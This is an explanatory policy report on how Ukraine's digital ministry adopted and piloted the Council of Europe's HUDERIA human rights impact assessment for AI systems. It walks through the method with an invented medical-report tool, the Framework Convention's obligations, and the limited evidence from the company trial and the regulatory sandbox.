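# Ukraine's use of the HUDERIA human rights assessment for AI systems

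## What HUDERIA is and why Ukraine's digital ministry chose it

HUDERIA is a method for assessing how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe publishes it as non-binding guidance for developers and public bodies. In Ukraine, the Ministry of Digital Transformation (Mintsyfra) leads civilian AI policy. In 2023 the ministry included HUDERIA among the tools that Ukrainian companies could use voluntarily while the country prepared for a binding AI law, and in 2024–2025 it tried the method with a group of them.

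The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union. It has 46 member states to the EU's 27, according to SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention*. It works mainly on human rights and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Ukraine belongs to the Council of Europe and is a candidate for EU membership, and its AI policy draws on both organisations. HUDERIA comes from the Council of Europe, as does a 2024 treaty on AI that Ukraine has signed. Ukraine is modelling its future AI law on the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets requirements for AI systems according to the risk they pose.

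A human rights impact assessment examines how a system could harm people's rights, even if it works as intended. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, may do exactly what the company wanted and still mark down women because its training data came from managers who preferred men. An assessor starts by identifying whom the system could affect and which of their rights are at stake, then considers how serious the harm would be (scale), how many people it would reach (scope), whether it could be undone (reversibility) and how likely it is (probability). The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) uses these four variables, all familiar from earlier human rights practice. The findings determine what the developer should change, and sometimes whether to build the system at all. The assessment has four elements: a context-based risk analysis, engagement with the people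 concerned, a fuller risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan.

### Tools first, law second

HUDERIA entered Ukrainian policy through a short set of slides from the Ministry of Digital Transformation, *Дорожня карта з регулювання штучного інтелекту в Україні* ("Roadmap for regulating artificial intelligence in Ukraine"). The ministry wrote the roadmap with an expert advisory committee, according to the OECD AI policy database entry *Roadmap for AI Regulation in Ukraine* (2025). The ministry announced the roadmap on 6 October 2023 in *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023), describing it as a "bottom-up approach" in two stages. During the first, voluntary stage, which the ministry expected to last two to three years, companies would receive guidance and tools but no new legal duties. Ukraine would then adopt its own counterpart of the AI Act, possibly in parts, on a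 tentative timeline running to 2027.

The ministry explained this order in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine*, which it opened for consultation in June 2024. Its main reason was that the state lacked the capacity to enforce an AI law. The ministry argued that a ban people can enforce only through the courts works badly against automated systems, because they repeat the same violation until someone orders them to stop. An AI law therefore needs a regulator that can act quickly. Ukraine had none, and the ministry thought it "extremely unlikely" that a country at war would find the money and people to create one. It noted that the British government intended to spend £10 million just on strengthening existing regulators. Without an effective regulator, the ministry expected, the state would be unable to fine or ban every product that broke the law.

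Companies also needed time, and many of them would have to satisfy the EU's rules in any case. In a survey of the Ukrainian AI sector that the ministry cited, 125 of 219 companies were headquartered abroad. The ministry saw no advantage in being among the first countries to regulate such a new technology, and preferred to "learn from other people's mistakes". Public opposition does not seem to have been the obstacle, since 45% of Ukrainians in a Kantar poll that the ministry quoted wanted a law on AI and 14% opposed one.

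The voluntary stage could only be preparation for binding law, which the EU required for accession. At a meeting with Ukraine and Moldova in April 2024, EU representatives told both candidates to write the AI Act into national law and have a supervisory body ready before they joined. They added that the Council of Europe's treaty could not substitute for the Act. They set no dates for particular provisions, which left the ministry some freedom over the pace. dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law* reported that the ministry was still planning to draft the law in 2026.

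The argument about capacity is persuasive, but waiting leaves anyone harmed by an AI system in the meantime with only existing law, chiefly the law on personal data, which already gives some protection against automated decisions with legal consequences. The ministry expected the voluntary tools to protect people indirectly, by increasing the number of responsible products on the market. That depends on the makers of risky products using them, which they are not required to do during the voluntary stage.

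### What HUDERIA was meant to add

The roadmap and the White Paper between them contain these tools for the voluntary stage:

| Tool | What the ministry planned |
|---|---|
| Human rights impact assessment (HUDERIA in the roadmap) | Questions that help to rate a product's impact on human rights as low, medium or high |
| Regulatory sandbox | A controlled setting in which companies develop or test products against future legal requirements, with help from state experts |
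| White Paper | An account of the coming rules, so that companies can plan |
| Guides | General recommendations, and others for single sectors such as the media |
| Voluntary codes of conduct | Commitments that companies sign, with reputation as the only sanction |
| Voluntary labelling | A web form on which developers disclose facts about training data, algorithms and possible outputs |

In the White Paper, the ministry added a legal advice platform for companies that would not get into the sandbox. It also planned a web portal, already outlined in the roadmap, to bring all these tools together. In December 2025, Ukraine's contact point for the OECD database reported in the entry *White Paper on AI Regulation in Ukraine* (2025) that 14 companies had signed the voluntary code. Guides were available for developers, universities, schools, civil servants, the media, advertising and intellectual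 property. The same entry lists the adaptation of HUDERIA among the measures then under way.

The ministry called the impact assessment a "key tool" because two of the others depended on it. The sandbox would have few places, mainly for products with a medium or high impact on human rights, so products had to be rated before they could be selected. Companies using the legal advice platform also needed a rating before anyone could tell them which future requirements to prepare for. Companies could also run the assessment on their own, and public bodies could apply it to systems they build or use. The state could learn how many risky products are on the Ukrainian market, and the officials of a future regulator would get practice in judging them.

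A rating falls far short of a legal check. The ministry reserved the sandbox for screening products against all future requirements, and described the assessment as the way into it. It also warned that rating an AI product takes more work than the seemingly similar assessments companies carry out for personal data, so it promised state help.

The ministry's reasons for choosing HUDERIA in particular are less well documented. It named HUDERIA in the roadmap, but in the White Paper it wrote more loosely of developing or adapting "a methodology" and of joining a pilot of the one the Council of Europe was then preparing. It did not compare candidate methods there. The reasons it gave were that experts abroad had already done much of the work and that taking part in the pilot would train Ukrainian officials. Ukraine was also familiar with the project because it had sat on the Council of Europe's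 AI committees since 2020. Compatibility with EU law probably mattered too, since the Council of Europe wants HUDERIA to work alongside the fundamental rights impact assessment in the AI Act. The International Bar Association's *Regulation of artificial intelligence* later described the Ukrainian assessment method as based on HUDERIA.

### A method still in draft

HUDERIA was unfinished when the ministry chose it. It began with the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe ran from 2019 to 2021 to examine whether AI needed new legal rules. A working group of that committee outlined an impact assessment and asked the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to develop it into a full proposal, which was published in 2022. The successor body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, adopted the HUDERIA Methodology on 28 November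 2024, more than a year after the Ukrainian roadmap. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, approved it on 26 February 2025.

The Methodology is the general part of HUDERIA. A second document, the HUDERIA Model, provides the lists and worksheets an assessor would use. The Committee of Ministers approved the Model's first instalment, which covers only the context-based risk analysis, on 25 February 2026.

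Anything the ministry wrote about HUDERIA before the end of November 2024 therefore refers to a draft. This timing may also help explain why the ministry's timetable has slowed. Its 2023 roadmap scheduled the pilot first and then the adaptation of the method to Ukraine, on a chart that ended in 2025. On the ministry's current page, *Regulation*, the adaptation runs to 2026.

### Whom HUDERIA and the treaty bind

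The Council of Europe describes HUDERIA as stand-alone guidance without legal effect, and says it is not an aid to interpreting the Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that came out of the same committees. The Council of Europe (2024) opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Once in force, it binds the states that ratify it. Those states may use all or part of HUDERIA, or another method, as long as they meet the treaty's risk management duties.

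Article 16 contains those duties. Each state must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures should be proportionate to the risk, and they must:

- take account of the context and intended use of a system;
- take account of how severe and how probable the potential impacts are;
- consider, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights the system may affect;
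- apply repeatedly over the system's whole life;
- include monitoring for risks and harm;
- include written records of risks, impacts and the way of managing them;
- require, where appropriate, testing before first use and after significant changes.

States must also seek to ensure that any harm discovered is adequately addressed, and must consider whether to impose a moratorium or ban on certain uses.

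A voluntary programme may count towards a state's obligations under the treaty, since the Council of Europe (2024) accepted in its explanatory report that a state's measures may include administrative and non-binding ones. But HUDERIA would not be enough on its own. Article 14 requires an effective way for people to complain to the competent authorities, and Article 26 requires independent oversight with adequate powers and resources. No assessment method can provide either. If a state's developers mostly ignored the method, the state would struggle to show that it had met even Article 16.

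A state must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, it must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. Norway chose to apply the treaty's obligations to companies, and the EU declared that it would do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying them, according to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. HUDERIA and the voluntary codes would be natural candidates until Ukraine has an AI law. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticizes this latitude,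 arguing that unclear scope makes the law less predictable, a serious problem when private companies develop and deploy so much of the technology.

States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. The same commentary calls this a blanket exemption, a description that ignores the condition. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely, with no such condition. The treaty also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights.

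In the White Paper, the ministry similarly ruled out regulating military AI, arguing that limits on one side only would help Russia and that rules for it belong in international humanitarian law. The exclusion covers a large part of Ukraine's use of AI. When Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister, presented the roadmap in 2023, he singled out military uses such as tracking enemy equipment and guiding drones as especially important.

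Ukraine signed the Framework Convention on 15 May 2025 in Strasbourg. The Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukraine joins Council of Europe convention on AI* (2025) reports that the ministry presented it as a set of principles for the state to follow when it writes laws and uses AI in the public sector. A second Ukrainian declaration suspends the treaty's application in territory under Russian occupation until Ukraine regains control. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers has since approved an action plan for Ukraine for 2027–2030 that makes AI an official priority for the first time, according to the Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine's *Мінцифри* notice.

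Ukraine has signed the treaty but becomes a party only if parliament ratifies it, and on 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database showed no Ukrainian ratification. Of the 21 signatories, only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The treaty enters into force about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so four more ratifications were needed, at least three of them from member states. Until the treaty is in force and Ukraine has ratified it, Article 16 does not bind the Ukrainian government, and using HUDERIA is voluntary for the ministry, as it is for the companies.

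## How to carry out a HUDERIA assessment

The Council of Europe recommends that a HUDERIA assessment team combine technical and non-technical people, with expertise in fields such as human rights, data protection, data science and testing. Few small companies employ experts in all these fields, so many would need outside help. The team normally works through the four elements in order, starting with the context-based risk analysis (COBRA), and then reviews the results for as long as the system is in use.

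In this invented example, a company has built a tool that records a doctor's conversation with a patient, transcribes it and drafts the medical report. A hospital network wants to use it for 8,000 reports a day, one per patient. In tests, 80 of every 8,000 drafts contained a serious error, such as a wrong dose or a missing allergy.

### Context-based risk analysis

COBRA begins with scoping. The team writes down what the system is for, where people will use it, how much humans intervene and what data it was trained on. It also lists everyone the system may affect and who is responsible for what. Much of this is already in the business case or project charter.

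The main scoping decision is how widely to draw the assessment's boundary. If the company looks only at its software, the assessment is quick and covers only what the company controls, but the tool then looks like little more than a typing aid. A wider boundary includes the doctor who signs the draft and the colleague who later prescribes from it, so the team can trace how an error reaches a patient. HUDERIA favours the wider boundary, since it treats technology, human choices and social structures as connected. The team scopes the assessment badly when it copies the product description and lists the doctors who use the tool but forgets the patients.

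Next, the team looks for risk factors, which are conditions associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not they cause it. The Council of Europe supplies five lists for this step and the mapping that follows. They are lettered A, B, C, E and F because the committee considered a Resource D but did not include it.

| COBRA resource | Contents | Use in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A: application context | 10 questions on the sector, existing law, reach, past bias and the environment | In healthcare, a faulty output can affect treatment |
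| B: design and development context | 16 questions on alternatives to AI, technical maturity, security, data and the model | The training recordings may include too few patients with unclear speech, and a single accuracy figure would hide this |
| C: deployment context | 8 questions on privacy, bias, staff, automation, misuse and closeness to decisions | Busy doctors may sign drafts without reading them properly |
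| E: areas of concern | 17 areas, with examples of AI risks and relevant treaty articles | Health, privacy and equality are all at stake |
| F: sectors and domains | 35 entries, each matched to areas in E | The entry for public healthcare points to eight areas |

Most of the questions are open, so the team must decide which need evidence and which need only a sentence. Short answers leave more time for the factors that matter, but they also make it easy for the team to reassure itself. For example, if asked whether its data represent the people affected, the company could truthfully reply that it recorded patients in twelve hospitals, but this would not show whether any of them had slurred speech after a stroke. The listed questions are also only examples, so a team that answers all 34 may still miss the main risk.

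The team then maps the impacts. For each area of concern and each affected group, it describes what could happen and makes a first estimate of the four risk variables:

- The seriousness of the harm (scale) ranges here from a misspelt street name to a wrong dose that kills a patient.
- Scope covers how long the impact lasts as well as how many people it reaches. It also includes a group's level of exposure, meaning the share of its members who suffer the harm.
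- Reversibility includes the effort it takes to return people to their earlier situation or an equivalent one. A doctor can correct a record in a minute but cannot always undo an allergic reaction.
- Estimates of probability rest on data, expert opinion and knowledge of the setting.

Companies in the Ukrainian trial had difficulty with severity, which is made up of scale, scope and reversibility. The word "scale" adds to the difficulty because in everyday English it suggests size, and one question in Resource A uses it that way, for the geographical reach of a system. Teams can also mistakenly call a harm mild because it is rare. A fatal overdose is severe however rarely it happens, and its rarity belongs under probability.

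The mapping should include benefits, because some people can benefit less than others. If the tool lets doctors look at their patients instead of a screen, patients whose drafts need heavy correction will gain less.

Triage is the last step of COBRA. The team may end the assessment because the impacts are unlikely or insignificant, continue with the other elements, or decide against building or using the system. Ending early spares makers of harmless products a good deal of work. Rejecting a system at this point is also cheaper than withdrawing it later. To help with the decision, the Council of Europe provides six "zero questions":

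- Does AI suit the problem, or would existing methods do better once their risks are compared?
- How well will the system meet the needs of the organisation using it?
- Will its impacts be fair across the affected groups?
- Are the available data good and representative enough?
- Are there enough people and resources to reduce the risks?
- How could someone misuse the system or use it beyond its purpose?

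In the example, one alternative is to have the doctor dictate the report, which avoids transcribing the patient. The team also needs to know how many serious errors doctors make when they write reports themselves, so that it can judge how much risk the AI adds. If the team concludes that the tool would save a lot of time and that the company can reduce the errors, it continues the assessment because the harm could be serious.

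The team should also reject a system whose use is incompatible with human rights, even if it has benefits. The zero questions lose most of their value if the company asks them after signing a contract, when rejecting the system has become expensive.

### Stakeholder engagement

The team now decides whether to consult the people concerned, and how extensively. Consultation can reveal harms that the developers would not have thought of and can build trust. It also costs money and takes up the time of people who may be ill or overworked, so its extent should depend on the risks found in COBRA. The Council of Europe describes five steps:

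1. Stakeholder analysis: identify the groups that may affect the system or feel its effects. The team should consider including those who are at disproportionate risk, especially vulnerable or have little influence over the design.
2. Positionality reflection: team members consider how their own background, education and position limit what they notice, and whose views are missing.
3. Objectives: settle why the team is consulting people and what it will do with the answers.
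4. Method: choose a form of consultation that suits the participants, the time available and the budget.
5. Implementation: carry out the consultation and document it.

For the reporting tool, doctors are the easiest group to reach and the most likely to praise the time saved. An online survey would add some patients but probably few with impaired speech, so the team interviews stroke patients in person, with a relative or speech therapist present. Several nurses mention that drafts for these patients read smoothly even when wrong, which makes the errors hard to spot. Nobody in the company had looked at errors by type of patient.

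Consultation becomes a formality when the design is already fixed, or when participants never learn what was done with their comments. To prevent this, the Council of Europe suggests publishing the findings and action plans and making specific people or units responsible for following up.

### Risk and impact assessment

The third element is mainly for systems marked during triage as posing significant risks. The team works out how each harm could come about, looks for harms it has missed, and re-estimates the four variables using better evidence.

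After the nurses' comments, the company sorts its test results by how well the tool transcribed the patient's speech. Of the 80 serious errors a day, 24 affect the 800 patients it transcribes worst and 56 affect the other 7,200. The error rate is 3% in the smaller group and about 0.8% in the larger one, so the smaller group's exposure is almost four times as high. The overall average of 1% does not show this difference, and neither would a simple count, since most of the errors occur in the larger group.

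Estimating the variables again changes the picture in other ways:

- The scale of the harm may be greater for patients who cannot easily read or correct their own report.
- The scope grows if other hospitals copy the error into their records, or if the company trains its next model on uncorrected drafts.
- Reversibility depends on how soon somebody notices.
- The probability of a serious error is 1% for an average patient, but with 8,000 reports a day it is practically certain that some patients will get a faulty draft.

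For the last estimate, the team should record which event it is estimating. A faulty draft, a faulty report signed by a doctor and an injured patient have very different probabilities, so a team that switches between them without noticing can make almost any system look safe or dangerous. Faulty drafts are easy to count, and counting them errs on the side of caution. Injuries matter most, but there may be too few in a test to measure.

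### The mitigation plan and remedies

In the mitigation plan, the team decides what to do about each harm, who will do it and in what order. More severe and more probable harms generally come first, as do those that delay would make harder to reverse. The Council of Europe ranks the possible measures from most to least preferred:

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Change the system or its use so that the harm does not arise | Doctors dictate reports for patients whom the tool transcribes badly |
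| Mitigate | Reduce the harm | A doctor checks every draft |
| Restore | Return people to their earlier situation or an equivalent one | The hospital corrects the record and the treatment |
| Compensate | Make up for harm when the other measures are impossible or ineffective | The hospital pays an injured patient |

The company would probably propose the doctor's check, which is cheap and fits existing routines. If doctors catch nine errors in ten, 8 a day remain instead of 80. But if they catch the same share in both groups, the error rate falls to 0.3% for patients with poorly transcribed speech and about 0.08% for the others, so the first group still faces almost four times the risk. The nurses' remark about smooth but wrong drafts suggests the real gap could be wider.

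The plan therefore needs a second measure for the smaller group. Retraining the model on more recordings of impaired speech would let these patients share the benefits, but it takes months and may fail. Dictation works immediately but takes up doctors' time. A sensible plan would start with dictation and bring the tool back for these patients only after tests show the gap has closed.

The hospital also needs to test the figure of nine in ten, because the Council of Europe warns that staff may rely too much on AI, making human oversight "illusory". It could plant known errors in practice drafts and count how many the doctors find. If they found only eight in ten, 16 errors a day would get through, twice as many as planned. A common failure is to write "a doctor will check" without giving doctors time to check.

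Legal duties limit these choices, as a team cannot trade a patient's legal rights for a more convenient mitigation measure. The plan should also set out how people can obtain a remedy. Patients need to know that software drafted their report, how to request a correction and where to complain. Existing complaint procedures should cover the tool, and the hospital must keep enough records to trace an error. The team can then return to the zero questions, and it should not release the tool if the remaining errors are still unacceptable.

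### Reviewing the assessment

The first assessment describes a system at one moment. A new model version, a security flaw, a harmful incident, a new law or a change in the population can make the findings out of date. The Council of Europe recommends planning reviews for every phase until the system is retired.

Suppose the hospital network opens more stroke units, and the number of patients with poorly transcribed speech rises from 800 to 1,600 a day while the total stays at 8,000. With the same software and the same error rates, the tool would produce about 98 serious errors a day before checking, up from 80.

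HUDERIA sets no timetable for reviews, so the team has to choose one. Fixed dates are easy to enforce but may leave a problem undetected for months. Reviews triggered by events catch problems sooner, provided somebody watches for those events. The hospital could combine the two by measuring errors in both groups every month and repeating the relevant parts of the assessment after each model update. Reviews tend to lapse when the developer and the hospital each think the other is responsible for them.

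### Choosing how to rate the risk

A team may turn the four variables into a rating using numbers, a risk matrix, written rules or reasoned judgement, as the adopted text contains no formula. The Council of Europe suggests only that the method account for grave harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many, and for widespread and lasting effects on democracy and the rule of law. Users may also change the order of the elements or leave some out.

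An earlier version was much more definite. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, set out the Alan Turing Institute's original proposal, which the institute submitted in September 2021. They gave each potential harm a risk index number:

Risk index = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

| Component | Points |
|---|---|
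| Gravity | 1 for moderate or minor harm, 2 for serious, 3 for critical, 4 for catastrophic |
| People affected | 0.5 for up to 10,000, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million, 2 for more |
| Likelihood | 1 for unlikely, 2 for possible, 3 for likely, 4 for very likely |

A total of 5 or less meant low risk, 5.5 to 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high. The highest score determined how thorough the later work should be. Leslie and colleagues added the points because they took each category to be roughly a multiple of the one below, which makes adding points similar to multiplying the underlying quantities. They gave the number of people half the weight of gravity and likelihood, which they regarded as the essential elements of risk. Gravity referred to the worst plausible case.

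A fatal error in the invented tool would score 4 for gravity under this method. If doctors' checks reduced its likelihood to "possible" (2) and the tool eventually served over a million patients (2), the total would be 8, or very high. A trial with fewer than 10,000 patients would score 6.5, which is still high.

The scoring made it easy to compare products and to see why one received a higher rating. But the score does not account for how harm is distributed, so the difference between 3% and 0.8% would not change it. It also does not include reversibility as a separate variable, which Leslie and colleagues left for a later stage with the affected people. The proposal itself is inconsistent near the boundary between risk levels. It describes a serious harm that is likely and affects up to 10,000 people as high risk, but the points add up to 5.5, which is moderate. The proposal presents the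 scores as provisional.

The adopted version is flexible enough for a small company to begin with COBRA alone, or for a hospital to build on its existing data protection assessment. This flexibility also avoids presenting rough guesses as measurements. However, two teams acting in good faith can rate the same product differently, and a less honest team can leave out a consultation to avoid embarrassing findings. Anyone judging a finished assessment should check which elements the team left out and why, and how it combined the variables. The Ukrainian ministry wanted low, medium and high ratings, but HUDERIA does not supply thresholds for them, so the ministry would have to set them for the ratings to be comparable.

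### What the HUDERIA Model still lacks

Users have more help with COBRA than with the other three elements of HUDERIA. In November 2024, the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) listed all the COBRA resources as still "to be elaborated". They now exist, but for the other elements a team has only the Methodology's general explanations and questions.

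Five components of the Model are planned in the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025), the mandate of the body that took over HUDERIA in 2026. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) records how far each had progressed when that committee met in April:

| Component | Deadline | Position after the April 2026 meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1. COBRA and stakeholder engagement | 31 December 2026 | COBRA part complete; engagement draft sent back for revision |
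| 2. Roles and responsibilities | 31 December 2026 | Draft to be prepared for adoption at the next plenary |
| 3. Procurement guidelines | 31 December 2027 | Passed to a working group |
| 4. Report on interoperability with other frameworks | 31 December 2027 | Passed to a working group |
| 5. Templates and workflow | 31 December 2027 | Postponed until the others are further along |

The next plenary was scheduled for 21–23 October 2026. The Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* lists it but not its results, so it is unclear whether the committee adopted the text on roles there, or has approved the text on engagement by written procedure. None of the five components deals specifically with the risk and impact assessment or the mitigation plan, although the templates may cover both. Until the templates appear, each team has to design its own forms for assessing how serious the harms are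 and deciding what to do about them.

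## What happened when Ukrainian companies tried it

The Ministry of Digital Transformation ran the HUDERIA trial with Juscutum, a Ukrainian law firm, and the East Europe Foundation. The American aid agency USAID and the British programme UK Dev paid for the trial through a project called "Support of digital transformation". The participating companies gave useful feedback on what they found difficult about the method. There is much less evidence on whether the method made their products safer.

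### How the trial worked

The trial began with a free 90-minute online seminar on 11 September 2024. IT Ukraine Association's *Responsible AI* (2024), an announcement from Juscutum, invited companies to learn about HUDERIA and test their own AI products in later workshops, so the participants were probably volunteers with some interest in the subject.

The main account of what followed is *From Treaty to Practice*, by David Leslie, who led HUDERIA's development and is now a professor at Queen Mary University of London, and Sofia Klymchuk, an adviser to Ukraine's deputy minister. The paper reports that the organisers gave each company a mentor with a legal focus, who helped it work through the HUDERIA steps. The teams recorded their decisions in a project summary report. Partway through, the participants asked for an introduction to human rights, so the organisers added a presentation on the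 basics.

It is unclear which version of HUDERIA the companies used. The seminar took place eleven weeks before the Council of Europe's committee adopted the Methodology, so any company that started promptly must have worked from a draft. That could have been the Alan Turing Institute's 2021 proposal, which had a points system, or a later draft without one. The ministry linked to both the 2021 proposal and the adopted text in its June 2025 advice to developers, which suggests it still found the older document useful.

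The companies also lacked the final COBRA lists of risk factors and areas of concern, which the committee adopted only on 5 November 2025. In a May 2025 speech in Strasbourg, Deputy Minister Oleksandr Bornyakov said that Ukraine was already piloting the method and looked forward to the HUDERIA Model (Digital Watch, *Keynotes*, 2025). Some of the trial's difficulties may therefore have come from gaps that the Council of Europe has since filled.

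### What the companies were building

Leslie and Klymchuk list six kinds of product but not the risks the teams found in them. For each kind, the table shows some questions that a HUDERIA assessment would have to cover and people for whom harm could be especially serious.

| Product | Rights questions | People at particular risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI video analytics platform | Does it identify or track people without their knowledge? Could it discourage them from joining a protest? | Demonstrators, and people whom the software often misidentifies |
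| Assistive technology for autism and trauma recovery | Who sees the health data? Could a bad response make someone's condition worse? | Children, and people in acute distress |
| Career planning tool | Does it steer people away from jobs because of their sex, age or disability? | People who have no other source of career advice |
| Fitness app that uses computer vision | What happens to video filmed at home? Could wrong advice injure someone? | People with injuries or disabilities |
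| Tool that fills out doctors' reports | Could an error affect treatment? Who can read the recording? | Patients whose speech the tool transcribes badly |
| Open-source intelligence platform, which analyses publicly available data | Does combining public facts reveal something private? Can people correct a false match? | Journalists, activists, and people with relatives in occupied territory |

The range is a good test of a general method, because the risks of a technology depend on how it is used. Counting shoppers with video analytics raises few of the problems that arise when the police use it to identify demonstrators. The Council of Europe's list of sectors links private security and public safety to seven areas of concern, including peaceful assembly, so a team that considered only data protection would miss part of the risk.

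It is also unclear how far the method covers the intelligence platform. A company could sell the same product to a bank, a newspaper and an army, but the ministry's advice to developers does not cover national security or defence. The advice would therefore apply to the bank's use but not to the army's, where a false match could be far more dangerous.

### What the participants asked for

The participants asked for basic training in human rights, more concrete examples for judging severity, and a way to check compliance with the EU AI Act alongside HUDERIA.

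Companies that want to sell in the EU need to know what the AI Act requires of them, and a HUDERIA assessment does not determine this. Whether the Act's strictest rules for permitted products apply depends largely on what the product is for. They generally cover a tool that ranks job applicants for an employer, but may not cover one that suggests careers to students. A HUDERIA assessment could reveal a serious risk in either tool. Without a guide to where HUDERIA and the Act overlap, a company has to describe the same data, users and safeguards twice. Small companies are likely to drop the HUDERIA assessment first because it is voluntary.

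The request for training suggests that developers had trouble with the method's starting point, recognising whose rights a product may affect. Most software companies know something about privacy because they have to comply with data protection law, but they have less reason to know when a camera system might interfere with freedom of assembly. The companies needed the training even though each had a legal mentor. Leslie and Klymchuk do not report whether the added presentation improved the assessments.

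The participants wanted the severity examples broken down by group, since the same error can harm some people much more than others. If the fitness app wrongly approves a squat, most users may have a sore back for a day, but someone recovering from a spinal injury could be hurt permanently. A team that pictures only the typical user would call the harm mild. More examples would also help different teams make similar judgements. The COBRA lists now include many examples of possible harm but do not sort them by severity.

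### How strong the evidence is

Leslie and Klymchuk both had an interest in the trial's success, Leslie as HUDERIA's main developer and Klymchuk as an adviser to the ministry that ran it. They call the feedback "strikingly constructive" and conclude that a well-supported assessment becomes a "catalyst for better products", but they describe no product that changed. The three requests are more credible than the praise because they reveal weaknesses in a method Leslie and Klymchuk were promoting.

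The organisers do not appear to have published any of the following:

- the companies' names, or how many took part;
- a finished assessment, even with the company's name removed;
- the risk ratings, or whether any team decided to stop building its product;
- which of the four elements each team completed, and whether it consulted the people affected;
- the changes that companies made as a result;
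- the hours that companies and mentors spent, or what the mentoring cost.

Companies have good reason to keep parts of their assessments secret, since an honest assessment lists a product's flaws. That reason does not apply to the number of participants or the average hours spent. The lack of a figure for hours is the most serious gap for a voluntary tool, because a company with ten employees will want to know whether the assessment takes two days or two months.

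The trial also did not test whether companies can use HUDERIA without help, since every participant had a mentor and foreign donors paid for the project. The ministry hopes that many developers will eventually assess their own products, most of them without such support. The participants had also answered an invitation to a seminar on responsible AI, so they were probably more willing than the average company to try the method. The trial shows that some companies would attempt HUDERIA with free legal support, and it identifies three obstacles they met. It does not show how many others would use the method or whether two teams would rate the same product alike.

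### Advice and training in June 2025

In June 2025 the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine published recommendations on responsible AI development, which gave all developers a short introduction to HUDERIA in Ukrainian. The ministry wrote them with its expert committee, the IT Ukraine Association, lawyers' and civil society organisations, and academic institutes. The recommendations are voluntary and let developers choose the form of the assessment.

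The ministry's recommendations partly meet the need for basic training. They describe 13 rights or groups of rights that AI may affect, each with at least one example. One example for working conditions is software that monitors whether employees smile at customers. The recommendations then go through the four elements of HUDERIA and the later review, using the example of a company that wants to spend less on human moderators by having AI remove offensive posts.

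In this example, the company's past moderation decisions may be biased, so the system could block too many posts from some linguistic or cultural groups while missing real hate speech. The developers know little about human rights, so they bring in outside specialists, hold focus groups with users and consult human rights organisations. They then revise the training data and the algorithm, add human moderators where needed and let users appeal when the system removes their posts. The ministry also advises developers to keep records of every stage, consider external audits and reassess the system if complaints or error rates rise.

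The example is weakest on severity, which trial participants had asked for help with. The ministry explains "scale" as the number of people who would suffer, which HUDERIA calls scope. A developer who copied this part of the example would consider how many people are affected, how often errors occur and whether they can be corrected, but not how bad each error is. Elsewhere, the ministry tells developers to prioritize especially critical harm. It also asks them to rate each risk as low, medium or high but does not define the levels. For the final review, it repeats the example from the mitigation plan, so developers do not see what a reassessment looks like. The ministry warns that the example is an introduction and does not cover the whole method.

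In the same month, the Council of Europe began more thorough training with the first HUDERIA Academy, held in Strasbourg on 16–18 June. About 90 officials, lawyers, technologists and civil society representatives attended, according to its *AI Risk and Impact Assessment* (2025). The Council of Europe also planned a separate meeting over the following two days for 20–25 technical experts to comment on how practical the method was for people who build and use AI. Leslie and Klymchuk write that participants in the Academy came from four continents and learned through practical exercises and examples.

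This is closer to what the Ukrainian companies wanted than a single presentation, but a course of this size can reach only a few people from any one country. It would help Ukraine most if those who attended then trained others. The menu of the Council of Europe's *Technical Cooperation* page now lists separate Academy strands for health and local authorities. Specialised courses could supply the kind of examples participants had asked for, such as how to compare a delayed diagnosis with a leak of medical records.

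### HUDERIA in the sandbox

The ministry and the Ukrainian Startup Fund opened the sandbox for AI and blockchain products in June 2025. Leslie and Klymchuk report that the ministry added HUDERIA to its list of expert services that August. This let companies get a free assessment with professional help after the trial.

It also changed the role of the assessment, which the ministry had planned to use to select sandbox applicants. Companies can now get it after they are admitted, as one of several services. This spares applicants a difficult task before they have any support, but the ministry loses a way to identify the riskiest products among those that apply.

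The sandbox team had 25 members in November 2025, including 11 lawyers, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *One year after the adoption of the Sandbox resolution* (2025). The lawyers' services included an EU AI Act check and a HUDERIA assessment, so a company could get both in one place. This partly meets the participants' first request, but the ministry lists the two as separate services and does not mention a common form.

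By June 2026 the sandbox had received more than 80 applications and 15 companies had finished testing, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *One year of the AI and blockchain Sandbox* (2026). The ministry said that expert advice had led to concrete improvements in products and business processes, but it did not say how many of the 15 companies had a HUDERIA assessment or which improvements came from one. The team chooses experts according to each company's needs, so the number assessed could be anywhere from none to 15.

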